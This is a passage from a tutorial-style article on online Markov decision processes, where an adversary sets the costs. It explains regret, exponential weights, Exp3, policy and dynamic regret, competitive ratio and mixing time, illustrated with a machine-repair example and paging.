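# Online Markov decision processes: minimising regret when an opponent chooses the costs

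## What is the problem, and which basic ideas does it build on?

An online Markov decision process is a model of repeated decisions in which each decision affects the situation the decision-maker faces next, while an outside party sets the costs. It draws on two older subjects, Markov decision processes (MDPs) and online learning. MDPs, which operations researchers developed in the 1950s, now underlie reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Online learning is the study of repeated decisions whose costs follow no assumed pattern. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) combined the two by keeping the MDP's fixed rules for moving between situations and letting an opponent change the costs at every step.

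### States, actions and long-run cost

A Markov decision process (MDP) has S states, A actions and a transition law P, where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action. A cost function $c(s,a)$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every state-action pair. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of choosing each action in each state.

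Take a workshop with one machine, which is either good or worn. Each day the owner either runs it or repairs it.

| State | Action | Cost | Chance that the machine is good tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 0 | 0.9 |
| good | repair | 1 | 0.9 |
| worn | run | 0.5 | 0 |
| worn | repair | 1 | 0.4 |

Suppose the owner runs the machine when it is good and repairs it when it is worn. The share of days in each state eventually settles, and the machine then goes from good to worn as often as it goes from worn to good, so 0.1 times the share of good days equals 0.4 times the share of worn days. The machine is therefore good on 80% of days and worn on 20%, and the long-run average cost is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 a day. If the owner never repairs the machine, the cost is zero until it wears out and 0.5 a day from then on, so the long-run average is 0.5 a day.

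The starting state does not affect either figure when each policy has a single long-run pattern that it reaches from any start, a condition called "unichain". *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, under this condition, the long-run frequency of a state-action pair is the long-run share of time spent in the state multiplied by the policy's probability of taking the action there.

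If the cost table is fixed, the owner can find the best policy by standard methods. In the online problem, the table changes from day to day, and the owner learns each day's table only after acting. The costs might change, for example, because the price of spare parts moves or because customers care more about faulty goods in some weeks than in others.

### The protocol, in one unbroken run or in episodes

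In the first version of the problem the process never restarts. Before play begins, the opponent fixes a sequence of cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_T$. Then, at each step $t$ from 1 to T:

1. The learner observes the current state $s_t$.
2. It picks an action $a_t$ at random, with probabilities that may depend on everything it has seen so far.
3. It pays $c_t(s_t, a_t)$.
4. The process moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$.
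5. The learner receives feedback about $c_t$.

An opponent that fixes the whole sequence of costs in advance is called "oblivious". It represents the worst case, so a guarantee against it holds for every possible sequence. Even-Dar and colleagues add that the analysis has to track expected costs, because an opponent that could respond to the learner's actual path through the states would be too powerful. The learner aims for small regret, the gap between its expected total cost and that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight.

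In this problem the costs can be arbitrary, but the transitions cannot. Neu, György and colleagues justify this in *Online Markov Decision Processes under Bandit Feedback* by splitting the environment into two parts. The MDP covers whatever can be modelled, and the arbitrary cost sequence covers whatever is too complicated to model, such as market prices. The split works only if the second part affects the costs and has no effect on the transitions between states.

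The second version divides play into K episodes of H steps. Li and Tsuchiya (2026) give its standard form in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*. The states fall into H layers. The first layer contains only the starting state, and every action leads from one layer to the next. The opponent fixes one cost function per episode in advance. At the start of episode $k$ the learner commits to a policy $\pi_k$, follows it through all H layers, observes its path and some or all of the costs, and returns to the starting state.

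Because of the layers, S counts a situation once for each step at which it can occur. If a mechanic restores the machine to good condition every weekend, each working week is an episode with H = 5, and S is 9 because there is one state for Monday and two for each of the other four days. The opponent can then set different costs for repairs on Tuesday and Thursday, even though it chooses only one cost function per episode.

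The restart limits the damage from a bad choice, so a mistake on Monday can affect only the rest of the week. In an unbroken run the consequences may last much longer. Most results for that setting assume a short mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the starting state has little effect on where the process is.

### Paging and inventory control

Even-Dar and colleagues show that several classical problems fit the first version if the decision-maker's own situation is treated as the state. In paging, for example, a computer's fast memory holds k of N possible pages, and requests for pages arrive one at a time. The state is the set of pages in memory. An action either swaps a page in memory for one outside it, at a cost of 1, or waits for the next request. With N = 5 and k = 2 there are 10 states, each with six possible swaps and one wait. With N = 100 and k = 10 there are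 about 17 trillion states.

The transitions in paging are deterministic, and the learner knows them. The opponent controls only the requests. If the next request is for page p, waiting costs 0 in every state that contains p and 1 in every other state. Textbook paging forces the computer to load a missing page at once, whereas here the learner may load it later or not at all. This difference changes the cost of any request sequence by at most a factor of two. Paging fits the protocol but not the unichain condition, which the same paper later assumes for its guarantees, because a policy that always waits keeps its first set of pages for ever.

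In inventory control, the transitions are random. A shop manager starts each period with some stock, the state, and decides how many items to order, the action. Customers then buy a random number of items. The manager knows the distribution of that number, and so can work out the probabilities of next period's stock. Unsold items cost money to store, and empty shelves lose sales. The opponent controls the item price and the storage cost, which may change between periods for outside reasons. Even-Dar and colleagues state the manager's goal as profit, which becomes a cost between 0 and 1 after a change of sign and scale.

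### What the learner sees

Full-information feedback means the learner sees the entire cost function after acting. In the episodic version, *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) defines it as observing the costs of all state-action pairs at the end of the episode. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the costs of the pairs it visited. In the five-day machine problem, the learner sees 18 costs a week with full information and 5 with bandit feedback.

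In paging, the learner always has full information, because once it knows which page was requested, it knows what waiting would have cost in every state. The shop manager also has full information if they can look up the period's prices. The workshop owner may not, because an owner who repairs the machine today learns the price of a repair but not what a day's output from a worn machine would have cost.

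Whether the learner knows the transition law P is separate from how much feedback it gets on costs. Even-Dar and colleagues assumed that the learner knows P and has full information about the costs. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (2019) drops both assumptions, and the newest results are for this harder setting.

### One state and full information: the experts problem

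With only one state, the transitions no longer matter and the MDP reduces to the experts problem, which researchers had studied for decades. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of A actions, incurs its cost, and then sees the costs of all A actions. The name comes from the case where each action means following a particular expert's advice.

The learner has to randomise, because an opponent that knows a deterministic rule can predict its choices. In each round, the opponent can put a cost of 1 on the action the rule will pick and 0 on all the others. Over T rounds, the learner then incurs a total cost of T. The costs of all A actions also sum to T, so at least one action has a total cost of at most T/A.

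Exponential weights, also known as Hedge, is the standard solution. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, traces it to work by Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994 and by Freund and Schapire in 1997. Each action starts with weight $w_1(a) = 1$. In round $t$ the learner picks action $a$ with probability $p_t(a) = w_t(a)/W_t$, where $W_t$ is the sum of the weights, and after seeing the costs it updates

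$$w_{t+1}(a) = w_t(a)\,(1-\varepsilon)^{c_t(a)}.$$

The learning rate $\varepsilon$ controls how sharply a cost reduces the weight. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, a cost of 1 halves it. Here is a run with three actions:

| Round | Weights | Probabilities | Costs | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 |
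| 3 | 1, 1/4, 1/2 | 4/7, 1/7, 2/7 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.57 |

The learner's expected total is 1.49. The first and third actions each have a total of 1, so the regret after three rounds is 0.49.

The general bound follows from watching the total weight, in an argument that *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) sets out in detail. Let $F_t = \sum_a p_t(a)c_t(a)$ be the learner's expected cost in round $t$, and let $C^*$ be the total cost of the best action. For costs between 0 and 1, $(1-\varepsilon)^{c} \le 1 - \varepsilon c$, so each round shrinks the total weight by at least the factor $1-\varepsilon F_t$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon F_t}$. The total can never fall below the weight of the best action, which ends at $(1-\varepsilon)^{C^*}$. Together these give

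$$(1-\varepsilon)^{C^*} \le W_{T+1} \le A\, e^{-\varepsilon \sum_t F_t}.$$

Taking logarithms, and using $\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon} \le \varepsilon + 2\varepsilon^2$ for $\varepsilon$ up to 1/2 and $C^* \le T$, yields

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln A}{\varepsilon} + 2\varepsilon T.$$

The first term accounts for regret from learning slowly, and the second for regret from overreacting to each round. Setting $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln A/(2T)}$ balances them and gives $2\sqrt{2}\sqrt{T \ln A}$. For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 429, or 4% of the largest possible total cost. For a million rounds, the bound is 0.4% of the largest possible total cost.

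No algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than $\sqrt{T\log A}$. If a fair coin flip sets each cost to 0 or 1, any learner has an expected total cost of T/2, while the best of the A actions has a total cost below T/2 by an amount of order $\sqrt{T \log A}$. The bound grows only with $\sqrt{\log A}$, which is important for MDPs, where one might treat every policy as an expert.

### One state and bandit feedback

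If the learner sees only the cost of the action it took, it cannot update the other weights directly. Importance weighting gets around this by replacing the missing cost function with an estimate:

$$\hat c_t(a) = \begin{cases} c_t(a)/p_t(a) & \text{if } a = a_t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The learner sees action $a$'s cost with probability $p_t(a)$ and records 0 the rest of the time, so the expected value of the estimate is

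$$p_t(a)\cdot\frac{c_t(a)}{p_t(a)} + (1-p_t(a))\cdot 0 = c_t(a).$$

For every action, the estimate equals the true cost on average, whatever that cost is. In the third round of the run above, a learner with bandit feedback would have taken the first action with probability 4/7 and recorded a cost of 7/4 for it. Otherwise it would have recorded 0 for that action, so the estimate averages to the true cost of 1.

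The algorithm Exp3 runs exponential weights on these estimates. The estimates depend on the learner's past choices, so they are not fixed in advance even when the true costs are. Exponential weights still works in this case, but a method that relied on costs drawn independently from one distribution would not.

The estimates can be very large when $p_t(a)$ is small. A crude analysis that treats each one as if it were the largest possible gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The better analysis uses the fact that an estimate of size $1/p$ turns up only with probability $p$. For estimated costs the regret of exponential weights is at most

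$$\frac{\ln A}{\varepsilon} + 3\varepsilon \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a p_t(a)\,\hat c_t(a)^2\Big],$$

and the inner expectation equals $\sum_a c_t(a)^2$, which is at most A. With full information the corresponding quantity is at most 1. The best choice of $\varepsilon$ then gives $2\sqrt{3}\sqrt{AT\ln A}$. For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds this is about 1,660, nearly four times the bound with full information. Every algorithm must suffer regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$ in the worst case, so only the logarithm is open to improvement, and Audibert and Bubeck removed it in 2010.

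### The Q-function

Both algorithms need a cost for each action. In an MDP the immediate cost is the wrong one to use, since it leaves out where the action leads. The Q-function corrects this: $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. In a process that never restarts this sum would be infinite, so one subtracts the policy's long-run average cost $\rho^\pi$ at every step:

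$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(c(s_t,a_t)-\rho^\pi\big)\,\Big|\, s_1=s,\ a_1=a\Big].$$

For the workshop owner who repairs only a worn machine, $\rho^\pi$ is 0.2. Starting with a worn machine, the chance that it is worn on successive days is 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and so on towards 0.2. The expected daily cost therefore exceeds the average by 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on, and these add up to 1.6, which is the Q-value of repairing. Running the worn machine for one day costs 0.5, which is 0.3 above the average, and the machine is still worn the next morning. The Q-value of running is therefore 0.3 + 1.6 = 1.9, which is higher than that of repairing even though running costs less that day.

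The same sum starting from the good machine is −0.4. *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes* (2024) calls such a value the "bias" of a state. The difference between two states' biases measures how much better it is to start in one than the other, so a worn machine is 2 units of cost worse than a good one under this policy.

In the episodic version the sum is finite and no subtraction is necessary. The learner works backwards from the last layer, with the value of every state set to zero once the episode is over:

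$$Q^\pi(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Consider the five-day week with the costs in the first table, and suppose the owner takes the cheaper action on each later day. On Friday, running a worn machine costs 0.5 and repairing it costs 1, and the repair brings no later benefit because the mechanic will restore the machine anyway. On Wednesday, running is still cheaper, with a total cost for the rest of the week of 1.5 against 1.62 for repairing. On Tuesday, enough of the week remains that repairing is cheaper, at 1.96 against 2.

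## What does regret against the best fixed policy measure?

Regret is the difference between two expected totals, each from its own run of the process. Let $s_t, a_t$ be the learner's states and actions in an unbroken run, and let $s_t^\pi, a_t^\pi$ be those that would have occurred if policy $\pi$ had controlled the process from the first step. Chandrasekaran and Tewari (2022), in *Learning in Online MDPs*, define regret against an oblivious opponent as

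$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t(s_t^{\pi},a_t^{\pi})\Big].$$

The cost functions are the same in both sums, because the opponent is oblivious, but the states differ. In the episodic version, let $V_k^\pi(s_1)$ be the expected total cost of $\pi$ in episode $k$, starting from the first state. The regret is then

$$R_K = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} V_k^{\pi_k}(s_1)\Big] - \min_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V_k^{\pi}(s_1).$$

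If regret grows more slowly than T (or K), it is "sublinear", and the learner's average cost approaches that of the best fixed policy or falls below it. If regret grows in proportion to T, it is "linear", and the learner's average cost stays above that of the best fixed policy.

### A policy pays for the states it would have reached

Suppose there are two states, B and G. Each step in B costs 1 and each step in G costs 0, whatever the action. The two actions, "go to B" and "go to G", always succeed. A learner that starts in B and always goes to B has a total cost of T over T steps.

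The learner's regret is T − 1, because it stayed in B at a cost of 1 per step, while the policy "always go to G" would have incurred a cost of 1 in the first step and nothing afterwards. Comparing the immediate costs of actions only at the states the learner visited would give a regret of 0, because both actions cost 1 in B. The Q-function does distinguish the two actions. Under the learner's own policy, whose long-run average cost is 1, the Q-value in B is 0 for "go to B" and −1 for "go to G", because one step in G reduces the total cost by 1.

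Comparing actions at visited states can also rank learners in the wrong order. Suppose the workshop's cost table stays the same every day. An owner who repairs the machine only when it is worn pays 0.2 a day, the least possible. The machine is worn one day in five under this policy, and running it then would cost 0.5 less that day than repairing it, so this comparison gives the owner a regret of 0.1 a day. An owner who never repairs always takes the cheaper action of the day and so appears to have no regret, but pays 0.5 a day, 0.3 more than necessary.

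The same issue arises in online control, where the learner steers a physical system with continuous states. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (Xu, 2026) builds a reference path from the paths the benchmark policies would have produced and steers the system towards it. Each change of reference adds the cost of getting onto the new path. The learner in B incurs a small version of this cost because it must spend one more step in B before it can benefit from G.

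### When the opponent reacts

An oblivious opponent is a reasonable model when the learner is too small to influence the costs. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) gives the example of a small investor, whose trades have no measurable effect on the stock market. A large investor's trades do move prices. An opponent whose costs depend on the learner's past actions is called "reactive" or "adaptive".

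Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, showed that the usual definition of regret loses its meaning against such an opponent. They worked with a single state and wrote the cost in round $t$ as a function $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ of all the learner's actions so far. Standard regret compares the learner's cost with $\sum_t f_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)$. This is the cost of playing action $a$ in every round while the opponent still reacts to what the learner really did, a situation that could never occur. They proposed "policy regret" instead:

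$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big] - \min_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a,\dots,a).$$

Here the opponent reacts to the comparison action as it would have done if the learner had played that action from the start.

A learner can have small standard regret without playing well. If it finds an action that provokes the opponent into setting every cost to 1 in the next round, it can repeat that action for ever. Its cost is then the maximum in every later round, but every alternative has the same cost, so its regret stops growing.

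Policy regret removes this loophole, but no algorithm can keep it sublinear against every reactive opponent. Let $y$ be an action that the learner picks in the first round with probability $p > 0$. The opponent sets all costs to 0 in that round. In later rounds, every action costs 1 if the learner's first action was $y$, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected cost is $p(T-1)$, while always playing another action would have cost 0. With two actions, the opponent can choose $y$ so that $p \ge 1/2$, which makes the policy regret at least $(T-1)/2$. The standard regret is zero, because all actions cost the same in each round.

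Limiting the opponent's memory makes the problem solvable. If the costs depend only on the current action and the previous $m$, the learner can divide the rounds into blocks of length $b > m$, repeat one action throughout each block, and give an ordinary bandit algorithm the average cost of the block. Only the first $m$ rounds of a block can still reflect earlier actions, which adds at most $m$ to the regret per block. If the bandit algorithm has regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

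$$b\,R(T/b) + \frac{Tm}{b} + b.$$

For Exp3, $R(J)$ is of order $\sqrt{J}$, and a block length of about $T^{1/3}$ gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. A million rounds would then be split into about 10,000 blocks of 100 rounds.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues worked out how the best achievable policy regret depends on the opponent. The rates below omit logarithmic factors, and the lower bounds of order $T^{2/3}$ assume that the range of costs can drift over time.

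| Opponent | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Oblivious, plus a fee for each change of action | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Remembers the last $m$ actions, $m \ge 2$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Remembers everything | $T$ | $T$ |

They also warn that some papers report regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ against "adaptive" opponents. Those results use standard regret, so they do not contradict the last row.

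States are closely related to an opponent's memory. The two-state example is equivalent to a problem with one state and an opponent that sets the cost to 1 whenever the previous action was "go to B". Regret in an online MDP is therefore already a kind of policy regret with respect to the states. Converting in the other direction can require many states. An opponent that remembers $m$ actions becomes an MDP with one state for each sequence of $m$ actions, which is 100,000 states for 10 actions and $m = 5$.

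Standard regret can also be far too large in an MDP with reactive costs. Suppose the opponent sees which state the learner is in and assigns cost 1 to that state and 0 to the other. The learner's total cost is then T whatever it does. In the resulting cost sequence, exactly one of B and G has cost 0 at each step, so either "always go to B" or "always go to G" would have had total cost at most (T + 1)/2. The standard regret is thus at least (T − 1)/2. The policy regret is zero, because any other policy would also have had total cost T against this opponent. In the experts problem the learner can protect itself by randomising after the opponent has set the costs, but here the opponent already knows the state when it sets them. *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes* accordingly guarantees vanishing average regret only if the environment is oblivious to the agent's actions.

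Dinh, Mguni and colleagues (2021), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary*, define policy regret for the full problem by evaluating the comparison policy on its own states and with the costs it would have provoked. They show that the algorithm of Even-Dar and colleagues has sublinear policy regret if the opponent also runs a low-regret algorithm, a case that belongs to the theory of two-player games. Opponents that respond to whole policies are harder to handle. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study episodic games in which the opponent also influences the transitions. Even if the opponent responds only to the current policy and always by the same rule, the learner may have to try nearly all of the $A^S$ deterministic policies (512 in the five-day workshop). Regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ becomes possible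 if similar policies provoke similar responses.

### Why one deterministic policy is enough

In the episodic version with an oblivious opponent, the minimum over $\pi$ could in principle include policies that randomise or that remember the earlier steps of the episode. Neither helps, because the transition law is the same in every episode. Let $C(s,a) = \sum_k c_k(s,a)$ be the sum of all the cost functions. Adding up the recursion for the Q-function over the K episodes gives

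$$\sum_k Q_k^\pi(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_k V_k^\pi(s').$$

This is the recursion for a single ordinary MDP with cost function $C$. The best fixed policy in hindsight can therefore be found by working backwards from the last layer and choosing, in each state, the action with the smallest total cost. Randomising cannot do better, because it gives a weighted average of these totals. Remembering the path does not help either, because the future depends only on the current state. If the transition law changed from one episode to the next, P could not be taken outside the sum, and a policy with memory might do better than any without.

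For example, suppose a repair costs 1 in odd weeks and 0.2 in even weeks, so that it averages 0.6 over an even number of weeks, and the other costs stay as before. On Friday, running a worn machine is still better. On Thursday, running it costs 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the rest of the week, while repairing it costs 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 on average. The best fixed policy therefore repairs a worn machine every Thursday, even though in odd weeks repairing it costs 1.3 and running it costs 1.

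In an unbroken run, the argument holds approximately if the process mixes. Even-Dar and colleagues show that after $t$ steps the distribution over states is within $2e^{-t/\tau}$ of the long-run distribution, where $\tau$ is the mixing time. These differences add up to at most $2\tau$, however long the run. A policy's total cost is therefore within $2\tau$ of its long-run average cost under the summed cost function, and some deterministic policy minimises that average.

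### Dynamic regret

The best fixed policy can be a poor benchmark. Suppose each episode consists of one choice between states B and G. B costs 1 in odd episodes and G costs 1 in even ones, and the other state costs 0. Over an even number K of episodes, every fixed policy costs K/2. A learner that tosses a coin each time also has an expected cost of K/2, so its expected regret is zero, even though choosing G in odd episodes and B in even ones would have cost nothing.

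Zhao, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes*, argue that in changing environments one cannot expect any single policy to do well throughout. They compare the learner with an arbitrary sequence of policies $u_1,\dots,u_K$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} V_k^{\pi_k}(s_1)\Big] - \sum_{k=1}^{K} V_k^{u_k}(s_1).$$

If every $u_k$ is the best fixed policy, this is ordinary regret, also called "static" regret. If the sequence may change freely, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret. For example, if a fair coin toss decides in each episode whether B or G costs 1, every learner has an expected cost of K/2, while the sequence that always picks the free state costs nothing. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (2026) makes the same point for online learning in general.

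The usual solution is a bound that grows with the "path length" of the comparison sequence, which measures how much the sequence changes. Let $\bar P$ be the sum, over successive episodes, of the absolute changes in the probabilities of visiting each state-action pair. With known transitions and full information, Zhao and colleagues achieve dynamic regret of order $\sqrt{KH(H+\bar P)}$ up to logarithmic factors, and prove a matching lower bound. The best learning rate depends on $\bar P$, which the learner cannot know, so their algorithm runs several copies of a static-regret algorithm with different learning rates and combines them by exponential weights.

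One change of policy adds at most 2H to the path length, since the probabilities in each layer add up to 1. A comparison sequence with $n$ changes therefore gives a bound of order $H\sqrt{K(1+n)}$. Over 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 1% of the largest possible total cost if the policy never changes and about 10% if it changes 100 times. In the alternating example the policy changes in every episode, so the bound is no better than the largest possible total cost, although the pattern is easy to see. A second version of the algorithm uses a guess of each episode's costs. If it uses the costs from two episodes earlier as its guess, then in this example the guess is wrong only at the start, and the bound is again of order $H\sqrt{K}$ up to logarithms.

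### The competitive ratio

The study of paging has used a still stronger benchmark, the cheapest sequence of actions for someone who knows all the requests in advance. An algorithm has competitive ratio $\alpha$ if, for every sequence of requests,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost of the algorithm}] \le \alpha \cdot (\text{cost of the best sequence}) + \beta,$$

where $\beta$ does not depend on T. Daniely and Mansour (2019), in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization*, identify two differences from regret. The benchmark may change its action at every step, and the comparison is a ratio.

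For a memory of k pages, the best possible ratio for a deterministic algorithm is k. The "least recently used" (LRU) rule achieves it by removing the page that has gone longest without a request. A randomised algorithm achieves $2(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k)$. With k = 10 these ratios are 10 and about 5.9, so even the randomised guarantee allows nearly six times the optimal cost.

Regret and the competitive ratio can rank algorithms differently, as two request sequences show for a memory of 10 pages. In the first, a program cycles through pages 1 to 10 for half of the time and then through pages 11 to 20. Any fixed set of 10 pages misses half of all requests, while LRU misses only 20. In the paging MDP of Even-Dar and colleagues, the state does not include the request, so a deterministic stationary policy either settles on one set or swaps pages at every step. LRU is therefore not in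 the benchmark class. In the second sequence, the program cycles through 11 pages. LRU misses every request because the next page is always the one it has just removed. A fixed set of 10 pages misses only one request in 11, so LRU has linear regret.

Daniely and Mansour give a paging algorithm that achieves the randomised ratio above. Over any stretch of $I$ requests, its regret against the best fixed set of pages is of order $k\sqrt{I\log(NT)}$, where $N$ is the total number of pages. The algorithm sees each request before it decides which pages to hold.

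Andrew, Barman and colleagues (2015) prove in *A Tale of Two Metrics* that if the learner must choose before it sees the cost, as in an online MDP, no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear regret and a constant competitive ratio, even for linear costs on an interval. In the choice between B and G, for example, the opponent can place the cost of 1 in each episode on the state that the learner is more likely to enter. The learner's expected total cost is then at least K/2, while the best sequence in hindsight costs nothing, so no finite competitive ratio is possible.

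## Why do states make the problem harder than the experts and bandit problems?

With a single state, exponential weights and Exp3 keep regret close to $\sqrt{T}$. Neither algorithm carries over directly to an MDP. There are too many policies to treat each one as an expert, an action affects later costs as well as the current one, some actions cannot be undone, and what the learner observes depends on which states its policy visits.

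### Too many policies

The simplest approach is to treat each deterministic policy as an expert and give it its own weight. Even-Dar and colleagues analyse this approach in an idealised setting: at each step the learner picks a policy and pays that policy's long-run average cost under the current cost function, as if it had been following the policy for a long time. The states then drop out of the problem. There are $A^S$ deterministic policies, so the experts bound becomes

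$$\text{regret} \le 2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{T \ln (A^S)} = 2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{T S \ln A}.$$

With 5 actions and 20 states there are $5^{20}$ policies, or about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$. Storing an eight-byte weight for each would take about 760 terabytes, and a computer that updated a billion weights a second would need 26 hours for each step. The regret bound grows much less, because it depends on the number of experts, here the policies, only through the square root of the logarithm. It is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, times the bound for a single state with 5 actions. Over a million steps it is about 16,000, or 1.6% of the largest possible total cost.

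The regret bound also becomes useless when there are very many states. The paging problem with 100 pages and room for 10 has about 17 trillion states and 901 actions, so the bound falls below T, the largest possible total cost, only after about $10^{15}$ steps.

The factor $\sqrt{S}$ is sometimes unavoidable. Chandrasekaran and Tewari prove this with S states arranged in a ring, where every action moves the learner to the next state. The learner visits each state T/S times, and its choices in one state have no effect on the others. It therefore faces S separate experts problems of T/S rounds each. The opponent can force regret of order $\sqrt{(T/S)\log A}$ in each of them, and the sum is

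$$S \cdot \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{S}\log A} = \sqrt{S\,T\log A}.$$

The best guarantee of Even-Dar and colleagues does not grow with S, but it requires a process whose current state soon stops depending on its starting state. The ring does not meet this requirement, because the starting state and the number of steps always determine the current state.

The learner can, however, avoid the enormous table of weights, for example by using "follow the perturbed leader". It keeps a running total of the costs of each state-action pair, adds a random number to each total, and adopts the policy that is best for the resulting costs. Standard methods find that policy quickly, and the random numbers stop the opponent from predicting it. In the example with 5 actions and 20 states, the learner stores 100 totals. In the idealised setting, Even-Dar and colleagues show that the method's regret is of order $\sqrt{TSA}$,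 somewhat worse than with one weight per policy.

### Delayed effects

The idealised setting ignores the time a new policy takes to reach its long-run average cost. In the experts problem, each round's cost depends only on that round's action. Guan, Raginsky and Willett (2018), in *Relax but stay in control*, say the main difficulty of online MDPs is that the current cost depends on past actions.

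For example, suppose a courier can be in town 1 or town 2 and chooses each day where to be next. Staying costs 0 and moving costs 1. The policies "always go to 1" and "always go to 2" both have a long-run average cost of 0, so exponential weights keeps their weights equal. A courier who draws a policy afresh each day therefore picks each with probability 1/2. In the idealised setting the cost is 0, but the courier actually moves on half the days on average, so the expected total cost over T days is about T/2. Following either policy throughout would cost at most 1.

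The workshop shows the same effect when changing policy is a good idea. Suppose the machine is worn and the owner, who has never repaired it, now starts repairing it whenever it is worn. By the earlier Q-function calculation, starting with a worn machine makes the owner pay 1.6 more in total than the new policy's long-run average of 0.2 a day would give. Without the change the owner would have paid 0.5 a day, so the new policy's total cost is lower only from the sixth day.

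The mixing time limits how long such effects can last. Let $P^\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under policy $\pi$, and let $d$ be a row vector with the probability of being in each state, so that $dP^\pi$ gives these probabilities one step later. Even-Dar and colleagues assume that there is a number $\tau$ such that, for every policy $\pi$ and all distributions $d$ and $d'$,

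$$\|dP^\pi - d'P^\pi\|_1 \le e^{-1/\tau}\,\|d-d'\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The smallest such $\tau$ is the mixing time. In words, if two copies of the process start differently and follow the same policy, the difference between their distributions shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step.

Suppose two owners follow the same policy, but one starts with a good machine and the other with a worn one. If the policy is to repair a worn machine, the two machines are good the next day with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, so the difference between the probabilities has halved from 1 to 0.5. If the policy is to run a worn machine, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0, and the difference has shrunk by only a tenth. The policy under which the difference shrinks most slowly sets the mixing time $\tau$, so $e^{-1/\tau} = 0.9$ and $\tau$ is about 9.5 days.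 Neu and colleagues point out that checking deterministic policies is enough.

The effect of a change of policy follows from this condition. Let $d^\pi$ be the long-run distribution of the new policy, which $P^\pi$ leaves unchanged, and let $d$ be the distribution at the moment of the change. Applying the condition $t$ times gives the bound quoted earlier for a fixed policy:

$$\|d(P^\pi)^t - d^\pi\|_1 \le e^{-t/\tau}\,\|d-d^\pi\|_1 \le 2e^{-t/\tau}.$$

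Costs are at most 1, so the expected cost $t$ steps after the change is within $2e^{-t/\tau}$ of the policy's average. Summed over all later steps, the difference is at most $2\tau + 2$. Neu and colleagues obtained this constant when they corrected small errors in the original proof. For the workshop the bound is about 21, while the actual total is 1.6, because the bound must hold for the slowest-mixing policy and the worst costs.

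A learner that changes its policy $n$ times therefore pays at most $n(2\tau+2)$ on top of the idealised cost. If it makes about $\sqrt{T}$ changes, its regret can still be of order $\sqrt{T}$. It may also change its policy at every step, provided that each change is small. Guan and colleagues make this precise by splitting the regret against a policy $\pi$. Write $\rho_t^{\pi}$ for the long-run average cost of $\pi$ under the cost function $c_t$, and $d_t$ for the learner's actual distribution over states. If the benchmark is the long-run cost of $\pi$, then

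$$\text{regret} \le \sum_{t=1}^T\big(\rho_t^{\pi_t}-\rho_t^{\pi}\big) + \sum_{t=1}^T \|d_t-d^{\pi_t}\|_1.$$

The first sum is the regret in the idealised setting. The second measures how far the learner is from the long-run behaviour of its current policy. This second sum grows in proportion to T for the courier who draws a new policy every day, but stays small for a learner whose policy changes slowly in a process that mixes.

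### Processes that never mix

The contraction condition is stronger than the unichain condition, which requires every policy to have exactly one recurrent class. A recurrent class is a set of states that the process never leaves once it enters, and in which it keeps returning to every state.

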